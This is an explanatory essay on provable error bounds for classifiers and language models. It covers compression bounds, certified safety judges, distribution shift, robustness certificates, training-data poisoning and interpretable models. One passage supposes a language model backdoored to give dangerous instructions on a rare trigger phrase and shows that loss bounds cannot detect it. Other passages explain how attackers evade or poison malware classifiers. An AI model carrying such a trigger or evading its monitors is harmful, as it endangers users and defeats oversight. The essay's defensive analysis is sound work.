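A language model gives a probability to every possible next token. Its next-token loss is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. This loss has no upper limit because p can be arbitrarily close to zero. The bounds therefore apply to a "smoothed" model that mixes in a small equal probability for every token.

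Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, treated each document as one independent example. They trained GPT-2 small from scratch in a restricted form to make it more compressible, with a short list of numbers determining all the changes to its random starting weights. They proved that the model's most probable token is wrong at most 96.41% of the time, compared with 99.99% for random guessing, and that its loss is at most 12.12 bits per token, compared with 15.62 for guessing.

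The unrestricted model had a much lower measured loss than the restricted one, 4.35 bits against 10.53. But the bound on its loss was 70.76 bits, far above the loss from guessing. The restricted model had the useful bound, but it often wrote ungrammatical text.

In *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024) counted tokens instead of documents as data points. Tokens in a document depend on each other, but a version of the theorem still holds if each token is a random draw given the text before it. With a data set of 1.2 trillion tokens, the bound can then cover far larger models. They applied it to Meta's LLaMA2 models, compressed to 2 bits per weight.

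| Model | Limit on wrong next tokens | Limit on loss, bits per token |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA2, 7 billion weights | 47.50% | 4.28 |
| LLaMA2, 13 billion weights | 47.85% | 4.51 |
| LLaMA2, 70 billion weights | 58.26% | 6.39 |
| Random guessing | 99.99% | 14.97 |

The largest model has the worst limits because of its size. At 2 bits per weight, it takes up 140 billion bits. The compression formula allows about 20 points of error for a model of that size, compared with 6 points for the smallest model.

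These limits apply to real models that write good text. They concern how well a model would predict the next token if that token were drawn again, averaged over the passages already in the data set. They therefore don't cover new passages, such as a new user's prompt. Lotfi and colleagues argue that this average is still meaningful, because an estimate of it closely tracked how well GPT-2 models of different sizes did on other tasks.

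Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, tightened the token bound by accounting for how much the loss varies from token to token. The main part of their allowance shrinks in proportion to C instead of √C, where C is the description length in nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits) divided by the number of tokens. In their typical example, with 20 training tokens per weight, 3 bits per weight and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the allowance is about 1.8 nats per token, mostly because of the model's size and the smoothing.

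The training loss in this example is about 2 nats, so the bound is about 3.8 nats, compared with 11 for guessing. A loss of 2 nats is like choosing among 7 equally likely tokens, and 3.8 is like choosing among 45. When Finzi and colleagues computed the bound for the Pythia family of open models, it improved as the models grew, provided the training data grew in proportion. But the bound applies only to a compressed and smoothed version of each model, on passages from its training data.

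### Counting only the update

The description needs to cover only what the model learned from the data used to compute the bound. If the company downloads a network that others trained without the company's files, that network counts as fixed in advance, so the description needs to cover only the company's changes to it.

Lamb and colleagues use this to certify "judges", language models that classify another model's output as safe or unsafe. They start with an existing judge, such as Llama Guard, and change it slightly. In one version, training sets a single 2-bit number for each of the model's 32 layers, which takes 64 bits. Storing a separate scale for each layer takes another 512 bits, for a total of 576. Using one scale for all layers reduces the total to 80 bits.

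Suppose the company adapted a downloaded malware classifier with an 80-bit update, and the result misclassified 2% of the 10,000 training files. Lamb and colleagues' formula would limit its true error to at most 4.1%, with 95% confidence. With a 576-bit update, the limit would be 8.9%. The held-out test gave 2.25%, so the limit for the smaller update is fairly close, and computing it requires no held-out files. The company could also try 1,000 settings and keep the best, because recording the choice adds only 10 bits.

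Whether 80 bits are enough to learn anything useful depends on how good the downloaded classifier already is. Across five judges and four benchmarks, Lamb and colleagues found that the tightness of the bound depended more on the complexity of the update than on the size of the original model. Their certificate assumes that the model being supervised, its system prompt and the mix of questions it receives all stay the same. Changing any of these requires a new certificate.

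Other papers apply the same idea to different settings. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) concerns training in which a program checks a model's answers and rewards the correct ones, and it compresses what the model learns to as little as one number. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) leaves the model's weights unchanged and bounds the error of an instruction chosen to do well on examples. This bound depends heavily on the prior. With 1,000 examples, a 20-token instruction from a vocabulary of 50,000 has an allowance of 33 points if the prior treats all token sequences as equally likely. If the same instruction takes only 60 bits under a prior that favours ordinary English, the allowance is 15 points.

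For low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a popular way of fine-tuning large models, *Sharp Generalization Bounds for Foundation Models with Asymmetric Randomized Low-Rank Adapters* (2025) proves that the gap shrinks roughly like √(r/n), where r is the rank, or complexity, of the update, and that this rate can't be improved in general. The result is useful for choosing r, but it isn't a certificate because the constants in the rate are unspecified.

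### Stability: replacing one training example

Stability bounds depend on how much replacing one training example would change the trained model. A training example and a new example come from the same source and differ only in that training used one of them. If swapping them hardly changes the model's loss on either, the training loss should be close to the loss on new examples.

Older stability bounds needed assumptions that neural networks usually violate, or were calculated for the worst possible training set. Zhang and colleagues also pointed out that the standard measure, uniform stability, ignores the labels, so it can't distinguish correct labels from random ones. In *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds*, Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker (2026) instead start from the actual training set and use software verification to put an upper bound on how sensitive the training run was.

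1. Fix the training procedure, including its random choices, and pick a number k of examples that someone might replace.
2. Follow the training run step by step, keeping a lower and an upper limit for every weight. Whichever k examples someone replaced, and whatever they put in their place, each weight must stay within its limits.
3. Run a new example through the network with these ranges in place of the weights. This gives a highest and a lowest possible loss, and the difference between them limits the sensitivity on that example.
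4. Repeat this for other examples and other values of k, then combine the results, discounting training sets that differ more from the real one.

At 95% confidence and with the default discount, the expected gap between training loss and true loss is at most about 3.9 times the combined sensitivity.

However, this "expected" gap is an average over all the training sets the source might have produced. Like the result for three runs of AdaBoost, it doesn't limit the error of the one classifier a hospital is buying.

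An appendix sketches a bound for the particular model that was trained, but it is far looser. With 500 training examples, its main term is about 56 times the largest change in loss that replacing all 500 could cause. Guessing between two labels has a loss of 0.69 nats. For the bound to be lower than that, replacing the entire training set would have to change the loss on every example by less than about 0.012 nats, which would mean the training procedure had learned almost nothing from its data.

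In their language-model experiment, Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker trained a network with 16 hidden units on 500 tweets to recognise hate speech. The network's inputs came from a much larger language model, such as Google's Gemma-4-E2B, which they left unchanged and did not verify. In this and simpler tasks, their bounds were orders of magnitude tighter than earlier bounds with valid proofs, and competitive with numerical estimates that lack a proof. One of those estimates repeatedly fell below the true gap on a toy data set. Computing the bounds took only seconds. However, the bounds loosened as the researchers added layers, because the ranges widen at every layer, and longer training can widen the ranges further.

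The method also needed 500 separate validation tweets to estimate the average sensitivity. An ordinary held-out test on 500 tweets would bound the finished classifier's true error at 5.5 percentage points above its measured error, which would be simpler and more relevant for a buyer.

### From next-token loss to harmful actions

Next-token loss measures how well a model predicts existing text. Suppose a model gives dangerous instructions whenever a prompt contains a certain rare phrase, and otherwise behaves well. If the phrase appears in one document in a million, even the worst possible predictions in those documents would raise the average loss by only about 0.00001 nats. The allowance in Finzi and colleagues' example is more than 100,000 times larger.

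A model can get better at prediction without behaving better. A perfect predictor of internet text would continue a scam email as a scammer would. The chat versions of LLaMA2, which Meta had tuned for dialogue, had looser next-token bounds than the base versions. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that bounding the quality of what models write may be more relevant.

A developer who wanted to infer a limit on harm from a limit on loss would also have to assume that any model with a loss below some level acts harmfully at no more than some stated rate. The model with the rare phrase shows that this assumption is false for any loss level that current bounds can certify.

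Bounding harm directly is more promising. The compression formula works for any score between 0 and 1, so a developer could score each complete task 1 if the agent did harm and 0 if it didn't. This requires a reliable way to recognise harm, and tasks drawn independently from those the agent will meet in use. The sample size is then the number of tasks instead of the number of tokens, which is too small for a useful bound if all the bits of a large model are counted. The bound could still be useful if the model is fixed and only the bits of a small update to it are counted.

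Certifying a judge that monitors the agent is easier, since its answers are either right or wrong. But the developer would need a separate limit on the unsafe outputs that the judge misses, as with missed malware.

Suppose the developer makes an 80-bit update using 10,000 tasks and the updated agent does no harm in any of them. Lamb and colleagues' formula then gives an upper bound of about 0.7% on the rate of harm, or 7,000 harmful outcomes in a million tasks. If the developer had kept those 10,000 tasks out of training and seen no harm, the upper bound would be 0.03%, or 300 in a million.

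## Extending the guarantee to changed conditions and to attackers

The 2.25% limit on the company's classifier applies to its average error, but attackers can choose which files to send. In the held-out test, the classifier missed 3% of malicious files. Suppose a criminal buys a copy of the product, writes 100 variants of one malicious program and scans them all. If each variant independently had a 3% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one would get through is 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 95%. The criminal can then send that variant to every hospital in the country. The bound is still true because it covers average error on files drawn at random.

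Files also change for innocent reasons, and someone may have tampered with the training data before the company collected it. There are theorems for all of these situations, but each replaces the i.i.d. assumption with a weaker one, which someone still has to justify.

### When the mix of files changes

Suppose that no kind of file becomes more than w times as common as it was in the company's test data, and that the classifier's error rate on each kind stays the same. The overall error rate is the sum of each kind's share of the files times the error rate on that kind. No share grows more than w-fold, so the overall error rate can't either. For w = 10, the company's limit rises from 2.25% to 22.5%. Above about w = 44, the limit exceeds 100% and so guarantees nothing.

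This allows for the worst case, in which the only files that become more common are those the classifier gets wrong. A company that knows which kinds of file have become more common can set a lower limit. Suppose half of its test files were malicious, but only one file in a thousand is malicious at the hospital. Harmless files are then about twice as common as in the test, so w is 2 and the limit is 4.5%. But the company also has a limit of 1.3% on the classifier's false-alarm rate, and since almost every file at the hospital is harmless, the error rate there is at most about 1.3%.

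*Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (Li, Namkoong and Xia, 2024) offers a compromise for when nobody knows which kinds of data will become more common. The user picks some attributes, such as a file's type and origin, and the smallest share of the data to consider, α. The method estimates the error rate for each combination of attributes and averages it over the fraction α of the data where it is highest. That average is the highest error rate possible under any new mix in which no combination becomes more than 1/α times as common as before.

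Suppose there are ten equally common file types, and the classifier errs on 1% of files of nine types and 11% of the tenth. Its average error is 2%, so the simple rule gives a limit of 20% for w = 10. The worst tenth of the files has an error rate of 11%, so 11% is the better limit. The user can also start from the highest acceptable error. If that is 5%, the classifier is good enough on every group that makes up at least a quarter of the files.

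In a data set on doses of the blood thinner warfarin, Li and colleagues found that a model's errors varied much more by age and race together than by either alone. They suggest choosing α from the size of the smallest group that matters, which was 5% for patients of every race aged 50 or older. The protection covers only recorded attributes.

### Files of a kind nobody has seen

If a kind of file that was absent from the training data appears in use, w is infinite. *Statistical Learning under Heterogeneous Distribution Shift* (2023) gives a minimal example, in which the training data contain the values 1 to n equally often and the value n + 1 appears only in use. The new value's share has grown from zero, so no finite w is large enough.

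The company can't rule this out from its data. A kind of file that is absent from 10,000 test files may have made up anywhere from zero to 0.03% of the files they were drawn from. If it makes up 3% of next month's files, it has become at least 100 times as common, or infinitely more common if its earlier share was zero.

An infinite w doesn't always raise the error rate much. If 1% of next month's files are new and the rest are as before, the error rate is at most 1% + 0.99 × 2.25%, or about 3.2%, even if the classifier is wrong about every new file. The company therefore needs to know what share of incoming files is new, which it can only learn by monitoring them as they arrive.

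Other theorems assume a limit on how far files move instead of on how much more common they become. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) bounds the rise in average loss by the model's sensitivity times the average distance that inputs would have to move to turn the old mix into the new one. Sensitivity is the fastest rate at which the model's loss can change as an input moves. If the sensitivity is 2 and the average distance is 0.05, the average loss rises by at most 0.1. Software can prove a limit on a neural network's sensitivity, but the distance is an assumption. A stump's answer jumps at its threshold, so a vote of stumps has no finite sensitivity.

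*Beyond Discrepancy* (2024) argues that both approaches can be too pessimistic, because new inputs may look completely different from the old ones and still be related to them. For example, a compressed malicious program might look unfamiliar but make the same system calls as the original when it runs. An engineer who knows about such a relation can use it, but then has one more assumption to defend.

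### What monitoring can supply

Unlabelled files from the hospital are easy to collect and can help bound how much the classifier's error rate rises there. The method in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* (2023) searches for a rival classifier that agrees with the company's on the old files but disagrees with it as often as possible on the new ones. If the best rival disagrees on 1% of old files and 9% of new ones, the error rate has risen by at most 8 points, apart from sampling error. The bound is only "almost" provable because it assumes that the classifier's disagreement with the correct labels rises no more than its disagreement with the best rival found. The paper's defence of this assumption is that nature doesn't choose the correct labels in response to the classifier. That defence doesn't extend to malware writers, who choose their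 files in response to it.

Unlabelled files can't show that the correct labels have changed. For instance, if criminals started using an ordinary remote-support tool to break into hospitals, files with the same features as before would need a different label. Researchers call this concept shift. In covariate shift, only the mix of inputs changes. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) points out that the usual definition of concept shift breaks down when old and new inputs don't overlap, and that users can't estimate existing bounds from samples. It proposes a definition and a bound that users can estimate.

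In *Available Guardrails*, Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a system that routes users' requests, declines to answer when unsure, and is certified to be right at least 90% of the time when it does answer. When requests outside its scope rose to 30% of the total, it was right only 75.3% of the time. Weighting each test example in proportion to how common its type had become raised its accuracy to 93.5%, but the system then answered only 45.5% of requests.

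Concept shift was harder to repair. At a severity of 5%, fresh labels brought the system back to 91.3%, but it answered only about half as many requests. At 10%, it answered none. A monitor that checked 2,000 cases detected a 2.5% concept shift only 11.3% of the time.

Larger changes are easier to catch. Suppose the company labels 500 new files and raises an alarm if it finds 16 or more errors. The alarm will go off about 5% of the time if the true error rate is still 2%, and about 85% of the time if the rate has doubled to 4%. By the time it does, the hospital has already opened some of the files that the classifier got wrong.

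### Certifying a vote of stumps

An attacker may alter an existing file. A classifier's robust error is the probability that it errs on a random file or on at least one permitted alteration of that file. This definition depends on which alterations are permitted. A common choice is to scale every feature to run from 0 to 1 and let the attacker change each one by at most a fixed amount, such as 0.1.

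A robustness certificate proves that no permitted alteration to a given file changes the answer. There are too many alterations to try one by one, but Andriushchenko and Hein (2019) showed in *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks* that the worst alteration can be found quickly and exactly for a vote of stumps.

Each stump uses one feature, so the total vote is a sum of contributions, one for each feature. The attacker can change every feature independently, so the worst alteration sets each one to its worst value. For example, suppose a malicious file has a size of 0.55 and a system-call count of 0.45. One stump, with vote weight 0.42, classifies the file as malicious if its size is at least 0.50. A second, with weight 0.65, classifies it as malicious if its size is below 0.60. The attacker can move the size anywhere from 0.45 to 0.65, which gives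 three cases.

| Size after the change | First stump | Second stump | Contribution from size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.45 to 0.50 | −0.42 | +0.65 | +0.23 |
| 0.50 to 0.60 | +0.42 | +0.65 | +1.07 |
| 0.60 to 0.65 | +0.42 | −0.65 | −0.23 |

A third stump, with weight 0.92, votes "malicious" if the number of calls is at least 0.30. The attacker can lower that number only to 0.35, so this stump's vote can't change. The lowest possible total is −0.23 + 0.92 = 0.69, which is positive, so the file has a certificate. For 1,000 stumps on 100 features, there are at most 1,100 such cases to check.

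### Deeper trees

This method fails for trees with several splits, because such a tree can depend on size and system calls together, and the worst size may then depend on the number of calls. Finding the exact worst alteration for an ensemble of trees is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast in every case.

Andriushchenko and Hein therefore find the worst alteration for each tree separately and add up the results. If the sum still gives the correct label, the file is safe. If not, the file may still be safe, because the attacker might be unable to fool all the trees with the same alteration. For the three stumps above, the sum is −0.42 − 0.65 + 0.92 = −0.15, so the method fails to certify a file that is in fact safe.

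They also changed the training so that each new stump or tree minimises the loss after the worst permitted alteration, or an upper bound on that loss, instead of the ordinary loss. The table gives some of their results, with robust error calculated exactly.

| Data and permitted change | Ordinary training: error / robust error | Robust training: error / robust error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Breast cancer, stumps, 0.3 | 2.9% / 98.5% | 5.1% / 10.9% |
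| Breast cancer, trees, 0.3 | 0.7% / 81.0% | 0.7% / 6.6% |
| Handwritten 2s and 6s, trees, 0.3 | 0.4% / 89.6% | 0.7% / 3.8% |
| RNA sequences, trees, 0.025 | 3.4% / 37.6% | 6.9% / 21.3% |

In the first three rows, the ordinary classifiers misclassify fewer than 3% of unaltered examples but 81% to 98.5% once an attacker may alter them, so an ordinary test would not have revealed how fragile they are. On the digits, ordinary trees often placed their thresholds close to 0 or 1. Most pixels are exactly 0 or 1, so a tiny change could move a pixel across the threshold. The robust trees nearly always split between 0.3 and 0.7. Robust training also made the shortcut more accurate. On the RNA data, the shortcut overstated the robust error of ordinary trees by 9.5 points, but that of robust trees by only 0.1.

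Later work clarified when exact checking is feasible. In 2020, Yihan Wang and colleagues proved that even votes of stumps become hard to check exactly if the attacker has a single budget to divide among the features, as with ordinary straight-line distance. In 2023, Stefano Calzavara and colleagues described tree ensembles that can be checked exactly and fast. In these ensembles, thresholds on the same feature in different trees must be far enough apart that an alteration aimed at one tree doesn't interfere with one aimed at another. Adding up the worst case for each tree then gives the exact worst case for the ensemble.

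### Neural networks and randomized smoothing

Verification software calculates upper and lower limits on every intermediate value in a neural network, layer by layer, for all permitted inputs. If the limits on the output are too loose, it splits the problem into cases and recalculates the limits for each. The verifier α,β-CROWN, which works this way, won the field's annual competition every year from 2021 to 2024.

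Progress on the certificates themselves has been slower. In Andriushchenko and Hein's 2019 comparison, the best network was provably right on 32% of CIFAR-10 test images when each colour value could change by up to 8 steps out of 255. By 2024 the best networks certified in this way had reached about 35%.

Randomized smoothing avoids examining the network at all. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter gave the standard version in 2019.

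1. Make many copies of the input and add random noise to each, drawn from a bell curve with spread σ.
2. Run the classifier on every copy and answer with the most common label.
3. Use the counts to find a lower limit p, with high confidence, on the probability that a noisy copy gets this label.
4. If p is above one half, certify the answer for every alteration of length less than σ × Φ⁻¹(p), where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve.

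The proof works because a small alteration shifts the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so the old and new clouds mostly overlap and the label's probability can't fall far. With σ = 0.5 and p = 99%, the certified length is 0.5 × 2.33 or about 1.16. Changing each of 100 features by 0.1 is an alteration of length 1.0, so the certificate would cover it.

This works for any model, including an opaque one, but it certifies the noisy vote instead of the original classifier. It also takes thousands of runs per file, and many models do poorly on noisy inputs. Length is a poor measure of small changes to every feature of a large input, since changing each of 10,000 features by 0.1 produces an alteration of length 10. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of test images for alterations of length up to 0.5. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues raised this to 71% in 2022 by using a separate model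 to clean up the noisy images before classifying them.

### From certificates to a limit on robust error

A certificate covers one file, but the company can combine certificates with its held-out test. Suppose 600 of the 10,000 held-out files are misclassified or lack a certificate. Each file either counts as a failure or doesn't, so the exact binomial limit applies as before, and the robust error is at most about 6.4% with 95% confidence.

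Attackers mostly alter malicious files, so the failure rate for those files matters more. If 450 of the 600 failures are among the 5,000 malicious files, the limit on that rate is about 9.7%.

This guarantee is much stronger than the one the criminal defeated at the start. If the original program has a certificate, every variant within the permitted change will fail, whether the criminal tries 100 or a million. But the criminal can also write a new program. If 9% of malicious programs lack certificates, about one in 11 attempts will produce a program that might get through after a small alteration.

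The limit also covers only the listed alterations. A malware writer edits the program itself, and adding one code library could change dozens of features by far more than 0.1. The original files must still come from the same source as the test files. If some kinds of file could become ten times as common, the limit rises from 6.4% to 64%.

### Whether training can find a robust classifier

The company may find that it can't get the robust error down to 6%, whatever it tries. Learning theory gives some reasons.

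*Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (Montasser, 2023) includes a result, from joint work with Steve Hanneke and Nathan Srebro, about choosing the rule with the lowest robust error on the training data. The equivalent method for ordinary error works whenever the set of rules has a finite VC dimension. For robust error, the method can fail completely even when the VC dimension is finite, and so can any other method that picks a rule from the same set. A robust learner always exists for a set with finite VC dimension if it may use a predictor outside the set, such as a majority vote of several rules. The number of examples the proof requires can grow exponentially with the VC dimension.

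*Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (Gourdeau, 2023) uses a stricter definition of success than Montasser's. Montasser requires the answer to stay the same under every permitted alteration, whereas Gourdeau requires it to be correct for the altered input, which may need a different label. For example, if an attacker removes the harmful code from a program, the correct answer changes to "harmless".

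Under this definition, no procedure can robustly learn any non-trivial set of rules for every possible source of data, even if the attacker can flip only one bit of the input. The source might produce only inputs that are at least two bits apart. Two rules can then agree on every input the source produces but disagree on inputs one bit away, which the attacker can create but which never appear in the training data.

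Gourdeau finds that more natural sources help only partly. Rules that require certain bits all to be 1 are among the simplest. Yet even for these rules, with all inputs equally likely, the number of examples needed grows at least as fast as 2ᵇ, where b is the number of bits the attacker can flip. For b = 20, that is about a million, ignoring constants. The number becomes manageable if b grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of input bits and similar inputs have similar probabilities.

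Letting the learner ask for the labels of inputs near its training examples doesn't remove the exponential growth for these rules. Robust learning does become possible for some sets of rules with a stronger kind of help, in which the learner proposes a rule and a helper either confirms that it is correct everywhere near a training example or supplies a counterexample. The helper has to search the full range of changes the attacker could make. For the company, the nearest equivalent is a team of analysts who try to get altered malware past each new version.

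These results concern what training can achieve, so they don't weaken a limit the company has already measured on a finished classifier. But they suggest that collecting more ordinary files may not improve that limit.

Montasser also considers attackers who may send any file. No classifier can be right about arbitrary files, so the learner is allowed to decline to answer. An algorithm called Rejectron trains a classifier, then looks for other classifiers that agree with it on the training files but not on the incoming ones, and rejects the files on which they disagree. For noise-free data, the error rate on incoming files and the rejection rate on ordinary files are both at most roughly √(d/n), where d is the VC dimension and n is the number of training files. With d = 10 and n = 10,000, this bound is about 3%, ignoring constants and logarithms. It would be much higher for the company's classifier,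 because a vote of many stumps has a far larger VC dimension.

### Tampering with the training data

The company collects malware from the internet, where attackers can plant files for it to find. Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, assume that each training example has a probability η of being whatever an attacker wants. They prove that a learner can guarantee an error rate below e on malicious files and below e on harmless files, whatever the source of the data, only if η is less than e/(1 + e).

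The proof describes two possible worlds. In the first, disk cleaners are malicious and make up a share e of malicious files, while screen recorders are harmless and make up a share e of harmless files. In the second, these roles are reversed. The attacker in the first world inserts screen recorders labelled "malicious" and disk cleaners labelled "harmless", and the attacker in the second does the opposite. Among the examples labelled "malicious" in the first world, disk cleaners then have a share of (1 − η)e and screen recorders a share of η. When η = e/(1 + e), these shares are equal, so the training data look the same in both worlds. No learning method can then do better than guess which world the data came from, however much data and computing power it has.

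For an error rate of 2%, the attacker needs to control 1.96% of the examples, or about 196 of the company's 10,000 files. Kearns and Li also proved that if η is less than e/4, a rule that disagrees with as few examples as possible in a large enough sample has an error rate below e. So if attackers control less than 0.5% of the files, an error rate of 2% is achievable in principle, though finding the rule may take too long.

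Random mistakes are much less harmful than deliberate ones. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) recounts that many efficient learning algorithms have versions that reach any desired accuracy even when nearly half the labels are wrong at random.

### Boosting with random label noise

Long and Servedio (2010), in *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters*, studied boosting algorithms that minimise a convex penalty, as AdaBoost and many of its relatives do. A convex penalty grows at least as much with each further step in the wrong direction as it did with the last. For any such algorithm and any rate of random label noise above zero, there is a small data set that the algorithm would classify perfectly after training on clean labels but gets half wrong after training on noisy ones. Neither stopping training early nor fixing a limit on the total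 vote weight in advance prevents this.

Their experiment shows how this happens. It used 4,000 examples with 21 features, each of which votes for one of the two labels. On 1,000 examples, all 21 features are right. On another 1,000, the first 11 are right and the other ten are wrong. On the remaining 2,000, five of the first 11 and six of the other ten are right. An equally weighted vote of all 21 features is therefore always right.

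They then flipped each label with probability 10%. A flipped label on one of the first 1,000 examples incurs a large penalty because every feature votes against it, and this penalty keeps the booster from giving the votes much weight. With little weight to distribute, the booster reduces its total penalty most by giving more of that weight to the first 11 features, which are perfect on half of the examples but usually produce a wrong majority on the rest. After 100 rounds, AdaBoost's average training error was 33%. Two versions with milder penalties, LogitBoost and MadaBoost, had errors of 30% and 27%.

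*What killed the Convex Booster?* (Mansour, Nock and Williamson, 2022) blames the failure of convex boosting under noise on the form of the final classifier, a weighted sum of a fixed set of simple ones. Many people had concluded instead that noise defeats convex boosting in general. The paper introduces a convex booster that can build several kinds of model. On Long and Servedio's data, it can fail as badly as AdaBoost when it builds a weighted sum, but when it builds a decision tree it finds the best possible classifier at any noise rate below one half. The paper was published in 2023 as *Random Classification Noise does not defeat All Convex Potential Boosters*.

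The two papers are compatible, since Long and Servedio themselves pointed to boosters with a different structure that tolerate random noise. *Boosting in the Presence of Noise* (2005) describes one whose error comes arbitrarily close to the noise rate, and proves that no efficient booster that treats its weak learner as a black box is guaranteed to do better. The company's vote of stumps is a weighted sum, which is the form vulnerable to random noise. It won't necessarily fail, because Long and Servedio chose their data to fit the noise rate and left open whether such boosters can tolerate noise that is low enough compared with the margin. A clean held-out test would reveal such a failure.

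### Certificates against poisoned data

A certificate can also cover changes to the training data. In a method that Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi proposed in 2020, the company would divide its 10,000 training files into 100 groups, assigning each file by its contents alone, then train a separate classifier on each group and take the majority vote. Adding or removing a file affects only one group, and so at most one vote. If 80 classifiers label a new program malicious and 20 label it harmless, an attacker has to change 30 votes to force a tie, so the answer is certain to stay the same after any 29 additions or removals.

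The company could certify each held-out file this way and apply the binomial limit to the number of failures, as with altered inputs. But each classifier would learn from only about 100 files, which would probably raise the ordinary error rate. Levine and Feizi certified at least half of the test images against more than 500 inserted images on handwritten digits, but against only nine on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images.

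The interval method that Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker used for stability bounds can also show that replacing a chosen number of training examples could not have changed the label a single small network gives a file. It shows this when every set of weights within its ranges gives the file the same label.

Both kinds of certificate are valid only if nobody has tampered with the held-out labels. If attackers might have corrupted up to 1% of those labels, the company may have counted 200 errors when there were as many as 300, and its limit on ordinary error would rise from 2.25% to about 3.3%.

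## Inspecting a model that people can read

All the limits so far on the company's error rate depend on labelled files, so they can mislead if those files differ from the ones that matter. A person who reads the classifier can use knowledge that the files don't contain.

In MIRI's 2013 overview, Luke Muehlhauser, then the institute's director, summarised what he called a common view of transparency. Testing a system from the outside gives some confidence that it will behave as intended, and people can check it in further ways if they can also inspect its workings. Neural networks and many other useful methods are hard to interpret, while decision trees, linear models and sets of rules are easier but usually predict less well. Muehlhauser thought that designers of safety-critical systems should put reliability ahead of capability.

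A commenter in an online discussion of MIRI's overview gave quicksort, a standard method of sorting lists, as an example of what testing can miss. Quicksort is fast on nearly all lists but extremely slow on a few. Someone who times it on 1,000 large random lists will probably conclude that it is always fast, but an attacker who reads the program can construct a list of a million items that takes about 500 billion comparisons instead of the usual 30 million or so. Another commenter doubted that reading helps, because reviewers learn from the names and notes in a program what it is supposed to do and then test it less carefully.

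A system of 200 logical rules may be easier to follow than a network of 200 linked probabilities, but Muehlhauser wasn't sure that this would still be true with 100,000 of each. He also questioned whether the type of method reliably predicts transparency, since engineers can express the same probabilistic model in either form. And he asked how much transparency depends on the interface people use to inspect a system. An unclear display was part of the reason an American warship shot down Iran Air Flight 655.

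Bostrom and Yudkowsky (2014), in *The ethics of artificial intelligence*, argued that algorithms that take over socially important decisions should be "transparent to inspection". They imagined a bank whose software never sees applicants' race but approves fewer and fewer black applicants for mortgages. An auditor may find it nearly impossible to learn why if the software is a complicated neural network, but might discover that a decision tree penalises people who were born or used to live in poor areas. Bostrom and Yudkowsky also wanted such algorithms to be predictable and hard to manipulate, which transparency alone doesn't ensure.

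### A vote of stumps as a set of curves

A vote of stumps is easier to read than boosted trees with many splits because it is a sum of separate contributions from each feature, which also makes it easy to certify against attackers. The three stumps in the certification example reduce to two short lists of numbers. Yudkowsky had used boosting as an example of a method that is hard to read, which is fair for boosted trees with many splits.

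| Feature | Range | Contribution to "malicious" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Size | below 0.50 | +0.23 |
| Size | 0.50 to 0.60 | +1.07 |
| Size | 0.60 and above | −0.23 |
| System calls | below 0.30 | −0.92 |
| System calls | 0.30 and above | +0.92 |

An analyst can plot each list as a stepped curve. The curve for file size peaks in the middle, so she might ask why medium-sized files should be the most suspicious. The company's 1,000 stumps reduce to at most 100 such curves, with about ten thresholds each, and these curves are the whole model. To explain why the classifier called a particular file malicious, she reads off that file's value on each curve.

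Statisticians call this kind of model a generalized additive model. The best-known version that uses boosting is the explainable boosting machine, which came from Microsoft Research, according to *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025). It builds each curve by gradient boosting, with small trees that each use only one feature. It can then add terms for a few pairs of features, and an inspector reads each of these terms as a coloured grid instead of a curve.

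Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, trained an early model of this type to predict which pneumonia patients would die. Each curve gives a score in log odds, so adding 1 to the total score multiplies a patient's odds of dying by about 2.7. The age score is about −0.25 for patients under 50 and 0.35 for those 85 or older. For a patient whose predicted risk would otherwise be the average 10.9%, being under 50 lowers it to about 8.7%, and being 85 or older raises it to about 14.7%.

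An inspector compares the shape of each curve with what experts know, then checks how much data supports each part. Caruana and colleagues trained the model on 100 random resamples of the patients and plotted how much each curve varied. The age curve fell after 100, but so few patients were that old that the fall was probably due to chance. A small jump at 67 looked more reliable, and they wondered whether changes in activity or health insurance at retirement explained it. The heart-rate curve was flat between 40 and 120, so they checked the data and found no patients in that range. Whoever recorded the data had apparently entered normal heart rates as zero.

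An inspector who distrusts a curve can redraw it or flatten it to zero. Each curve averages zero over the training data, so flattening one doesn't change the average score.

### The pneumonia model

The data came from a project in the mid-1990s that tested whether machine learning could identify low-risk pneumonia patients, so that hospitals could treat them as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate as measured by AUC, the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen one who survived. On one data set the neural network's AUC was 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of the features to a probability.

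The researchers also trained a less accurate system that produced readable rules. One of its rules was that a history of asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* recounts that the project's doctors decided the pattern was probably real. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, so hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, and that care lowered their death rate below that of other patients. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to admit might have sent patients with asthma home.

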